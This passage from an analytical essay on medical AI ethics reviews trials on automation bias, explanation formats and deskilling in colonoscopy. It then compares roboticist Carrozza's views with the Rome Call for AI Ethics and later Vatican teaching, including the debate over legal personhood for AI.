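The final human decision Carrozza described protects patients only if doctors can tell bad advice from good. Qazi and colleagues tested whether they can in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

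Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It was also a single course of twenty hours, whereas Carrozza had asked for training over a whole career.

Design seems to matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, by now an old model, in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points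 more often than those who worked alone. The other two forms brought no significant gain.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model. Their figures support this only in part. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw the list usually followed its first suggestion, while those who saw the reasoning followed the wrong advice about 30% of the time. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice no more often than those who saw the reasoning. Some of the reasoning's advantage may also have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it simply answered. An explanation on the screen may not describe how the program actually reached its result, so reading one is not quite what Carrozza meant by entering the process.

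The experiment raises another difficulty for her, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it was helping. The cases were 20 published teaching examples, not live patients, but if the same held on a ward, doctors given the final word would sometimes reject a correct diagnosis. Her principle would then have to rest on the patient's claim to have a person answer for the decision, rather than on that person being right more often.

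### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor who has the final word also needs to stay skilled. The best-known evidence that AI may erode skill comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that began using a program to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After its introduction, the program was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the program was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

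Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the program become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. This would be a serious problem for Carrozza, because the tool would weaken the person who is supposed to check it. But their study was observational, and the patients also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain, and notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. In the later period, even examinations with the program switched on found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than the doctors had managed before it arrived, so perhaps there were fewer adenomas to find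 that winter.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, this share was about the same before AI (28.3%) and after it (27.2%). For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed, but the remaining gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change in either direction.

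Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the second paper offers a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once the program is gone. But in a hospital that keeps the program, doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the system is off or fails. Sánchez suggests that such hospitals regularly test how well their doctors perform without AI, though nobody yet knows how often they would need to. The lifelong training in AI that Carrozza asked for may have to include practice working without it.

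## How do her views fit with the Rome Call for AI Ethics?

On 28 February 2020, three days after Carrozza's press conference, five people signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in an auditorium in Rome. Paglia signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano, the minister for innovation, for the Italian government. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) also lists David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, as a signatory. Sassoli spoke that morning, but he is not among the five listed in *The First Signatories* by the RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican body that promotes the Call.

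Paglia told journalists on 25 February that the Academy's focus on AI continued work it had begun in 2017 on protecting human life in a technological age. The Academy's subject in 2019 was robots, but the word "robot" does not appear in the Call.

According to the Holy See Press Office, Paglia called the Rome Call "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed. So the Call is not in itself Church teaching. It isn't much like a contract either, since it has no penalties and appoints nobody to check what the signatories do.

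### What the signatories agreed to

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has three parts. The ethics part begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its claim that all people are born free and equal in dignity and rights. AI must therefore leave nobody out, serve both humanity and each person, and protect the planet. People must also know when they are dealing with a machine. The education part is mostly about schools and the young, but it includes lifelong learning for old people, who should still be able to use services offline. The rights part supports new regulation, especially of riskier technologies such as facial recognition. It also proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could find out how an algorithm makes decisions and what it is for.

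Paglia (2021), in *Tecnologie digitali ed etica*, explained that human rights were useful to the drafters because people with different religions and philosophies can agree on them without sharing the same foundations or settling detailed legal rules. Relying on human rights made it easier for an archbishop and two technology companies to sign the same document, but it also kept the text general. The six principles at the end are very short, and Carrozza has said something close to each of them.

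| Principle | Wording of the Call, in brief | Carrozza's nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | People must know how the machine reached its result |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit | Treatment should reach people whatever their income or origin |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | AI must not reduce the doctor's responsibility |
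| Impartiality | Nobody should create bias or act on it | Diagnostic systems are open to ethnic, cultural and religious bias |
| Reliability | AI systems must work reliably | Different medical uses need different forms of validation |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | Patients' data should serve good purposes, "not for business" |

This apparent close agreement is weak evidence that either side influenced the other. Carrozza spoke before the Academy released the text. She may have seen a draft, but she didn't need one to arrive at these positions. Researchers working for the Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents on AI ethics and found growing agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found sharp disagreement about what to do in practice, so the details of the Call and of Carrozza's statement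 are more informative than the headings.

### Where they differ

The Call's principle of responsibility covers those who design and deploy AI, which in a hospital would mean the manufacturer and the management. Carrozza started with the doctor, whom the principle leaves out, although the Call's introduction does mention responsibilities that run from design to use. Giorgio, the patient whom a program wrongly cleared to go home, would need all of them to be responsible. *The call*, a summary on the RenAIssance Foundation's website, has a stricter rule: "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". That is closer to Carrozza's view, though it doesn't specify who that someone is.

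The website is also stricter about transparency. The 2020 text requires AI to be explainable "in principle", which, as Kahn pointed out, leaves open whether the explanation is for the makers, the users or the people affected. The website requires AI to be "understandable to all". Taken literally, that would rule out many useful medical programs, since even their developers cannot fully explain them. The duty to explain an algorithm's purpose is easier to meet and may do more good. It could have helped with the American program that picked patients for extra care, because doctors would have known that it predicted spending rather than illness.

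Carrozza's views go beyond the Call's mainly on medicine, which the Call does not discuss. Before the signing, the Italian news site ofcs.it reported that the planned paper would cover ethics, regulation and health, but the final version covers education instead of health. The site may have confused the paper with the Academy's workshop, subtitled "Ethics, Law, Health". If the report was right, the drafters dropped the subject on which Carrozza had most to offer.

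Carrozza's demand for validation is more specific than the Rome Call's line on reliability. That line amounts to a requirement that AI should work, and Kahn noted that researchers don't agree on how to measure this. Carrozza wanted each use tested separately, which a hospital could act on, for example by refusing to install a sepsis program that nobody had tested on the hospital's own patients.

Disability is the only subject from Carrozza's field that appears in the Call. The signatories wanted AI to help disabled people learn and become more independent. Their examples are remote work for people who have difficulty moving and technical support for people with cognitive disabilities. Carrozza would have little reason to object, though an exoskeleton might help people leave home, which remote work doesn't do.

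Carrozza shares the Rome Call's aim that everyone should benefit from technology, but she worries more about people who can't get it than about people who don't want it. On 15 December 2023, when she was president of the National Research Council, the Catholic newspaper Avvenire published an interview with her about a message on AI from Pope Francis. She told Lavazza (2023) that exclusion from the technological revolution inevitably increases inequality, and limits growth in the countries that most need it. The Call's line about offline services instead protects people who could use the technology but would rather not.

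Paglia applied that concern to health care in his 2021 article, asking who would protect patients who refuse a care device because it doesn't fit their idea of human relationships. Could they choose a human nurse and accept some loss of efficiency, or would the health service make them choose between the robot and no care? Carrozza's model of informed consent only partly answers these questions. It lets a patient refuse the robot, but that right is of little use if the hospital no longer employs anyone to do the work instead.

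The Call also covers subjects that Carrozza left out of her 2020 statement, the largest being the environment. The signatories wanted AI to help make food production sustainable, perhaps because the UN's food agency was present. Carrozza is stricter about weapons, though. The signatories wrote that AI should help maintain international peace, but they didn't mention weapons. Carrozza refuses to work on them, and in 2023 she mentioned international discussions of a moratorium on autonomous weapons.

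### Did Carrozza help to write or sign it?

She was not one of the Rome Call's first five signatories, and she does not appear as a speaker or moderator in the programme of the Pontifical Academy for Life (2020) for 26 to 28 February.

Others could add their names later. In March 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation's *Endorsers* list included 19 individuals. Fabrizio Clemente, a biomedical engineer at the National Research Council, was among them, but Carrozza was not. The list may be incomplete. Universities can also sign, so an institution she worked for may have joined without her being named.

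It is harder to rule out that Carrozza helped draft the Rome Call. Vatican News' *Pontifical Academy for Life* (2020) credits the text to an interdisciplinary working group that the Academy coordinated, but does not name its members. Carrozza would have been a plausible member, as an engineer and former minister who was presenting the Academy's meeting that same week, but that is only a guess. In the 2023 interview, she praised Francis's appeal for a "sense of limit" and discussed his message at length without mentioning the Rome Call. She might have brought it up if she had helped write it, although Lavazza didn't ask about it.

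There is better evidence that Paglia had read her. His 2021 article cites *I robot e noi* twice, once on the history of industrial automation and once for her definition of automation as processes that are independent of human action but still controllable, repeatable and efficient. He used her as an authority on technology, not ethics, and the article came out a year after the signing. It shows that the Academy's president knew her work, but not that her ideas shaped the Call.

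### From robots to the Call

The clearest link between the Academy's two years of work is a 2020 article by its experts in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It begins with the Rome Call and then turns to roboethics. The Salesian Pontifical University's *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era* lists eight authors: Edoardo Sinibaldi, Chris Gastmans, Miguel Yáñez, Richard Lerner, László Kovács, Carlo Casalone, Renzo Pegoraro and Paglia. Carrozza is not one of them. The team did have technical expertise, since Sinibaldi worked at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa.

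The article is about embodiment, agency and intelligence, and distinguishes artificial intelligence from machine intelligence and machine behaviour. In a passage that Paglia quoted in 2021, it objects that people reduce intelligence "to only behaviour", but also recognises that society and these machines shape each other. The same idea appears in the Call, which refers to technologies that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human".

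Paglia argued that even a robot with sensors and motors turns a few aspects of the world into numbers and misses countless others that a living body picks up. This is a reasonable caution about a robot companion, but it applies less to the wearable robots Carrozza builds, because a living person wears them. The artificial fingertip her group tested reduced a surface to electrical pulses, but a man felt those pulses and judged the texture himself.

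The authors were broadly confident about technology and wanted theologians and philosophers to join a conversation engineers had already begun with social scientists. Carrozza also wanted designers and sociologists to work together, but she did not give theology a special place.

### Can voluntary principles change anything?

Kahn predicted on the day of the signing that critics would find the Call vague and impractical, with too few ways to enforce it. Campaigners had already complained that earlier charters avoided outright bans on uses such as autonomous weapons. Neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud computers, and Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon contract. The Call didn't require either company to decide this. IBM has since noted that the six principles also feature in its own corporate principles, and if it already held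 them in 2020, signing required it to change very little.

Paglia answered that the first signature was "not a point of arrival, but a beginning". He hoped for a movement that would draw in governments, charities and other companies, and he expected signatories to accept the costs of keeping their promises.

The movement has grown. Cisco signed in April 2024 (Bordoni, *Cisco signs the "Rome Call for AI Ethics"*, 2024). That July the Academy and its partners, including a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, brought religious leaders to Hiroshima, where the RenAIssance Foundation counted eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. Qualcomm joined in June 2025 and Salesforce that October. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) also mentions many universities among the supporters. It does not name Google,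 Facebook or Amazon, whose absence Kahn had noticed in 2020, but its list may not be complete. The foundation's home page gives no total. On 16 November 2026 the Academy signed a cooperation agreement with the Abu Dhabi forum.

More signatures do not answer the objection, because fifty companies can ignore a principle as easily as two. Much better evidence would be a product that a signatory had changed, delayed or refused to sell because of the Call, and the Salesforce announcement includes no such example. In the Call's defence, its signatories accepted that legal regulation is sometimes indispensable, so they can't easily use the Call as an argument against laws.

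Paglia seems to have seen the problem. In 2021 he wrote that ethical principles must be precise enough to stop companies from exploiting them for profit. He did not think it was enough to teach people to be critical consumers or to rely on the conscience of engineers, and he wanted organisations to represent users at every stage of development. This goes further than Carrozza's emphasis on training, but she had never relied on voluntary promises alone. Her optimism in 2020 depended on regulation, and in 2023 she pointed to the debate on the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, as a sign that Europe was putting people first.

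By October 2026 the Vatican had largely adopted the critics' view. Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI researchers that many of the ethical principles are already known but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing. He called the need for these institutions the "most urgent" challenge, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

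### Vatican teaching since 2025

The Church has since addressed the medical questions that the Call left out. In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI could help with diagnosis and bring care to isolated people, but warns that it would deepen the loneliness of illness if it replaced the relationship between patients and their caregivers. It says that decisions about treatment, and responsibility for them, must stay with people, and it warns against a "medicine for the rich". Carrozza had made the points about responsibility and equal access five years earlier, though neither was unusual even then.

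Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is a formal letter of papal teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Published on 25 May 2026, it is about 42,000 words long and has an authority for Catholics that the Call lacks. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* and found it close to existing international law. The economist Daron Acemoglu was less satisfied. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), he wanted specific policies such as antitrust enforcement, rules for autonomous weapons and public investment. He also wanted engineers to build machines that extend human abilities instead of imitating them, and an exoskeleton is a very clear example of such a machine.

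A month after the encyclical, Leo said that nobody can call AI "morally neutral" (Welch, 2026, *The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'*). Carrozza had said much the same about medical AI in 2020.

The October meeting, which the Academy organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the risks of AI, revived a disagreement among speakers at the 2019 roboethics workshop about rights for robots. Leo rejected both rights and legal personhood for AI systems. He said personhood could obscure human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. AFPBB News (2026), the Japanese service of the news agency AFP, reported that he wanted developers to be clearly responsible for the actions of their AI agents.

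This argument is more practical than the one about whether machines can have intentions, and it doesn't depend on religious belief. Companies are also legal persons, and people injured by a company can sue it and be paid, so the argument isn't conclusive. But a company has assets, and a program has none unless the law requires someone to fund or insure it. If the program that misjudged Giorgio's heart were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell him to sue the program. Carrozza didn't discuss legal personhood in her 2020 statement or in the 2023 interview. Her rule that AI must not reduce the doctor's responsibility would count against legal personhood for programs if doctors or hospitals could also tell patients to sue the program. However, she put the main burden on the doctor, while Leo put it on developers.
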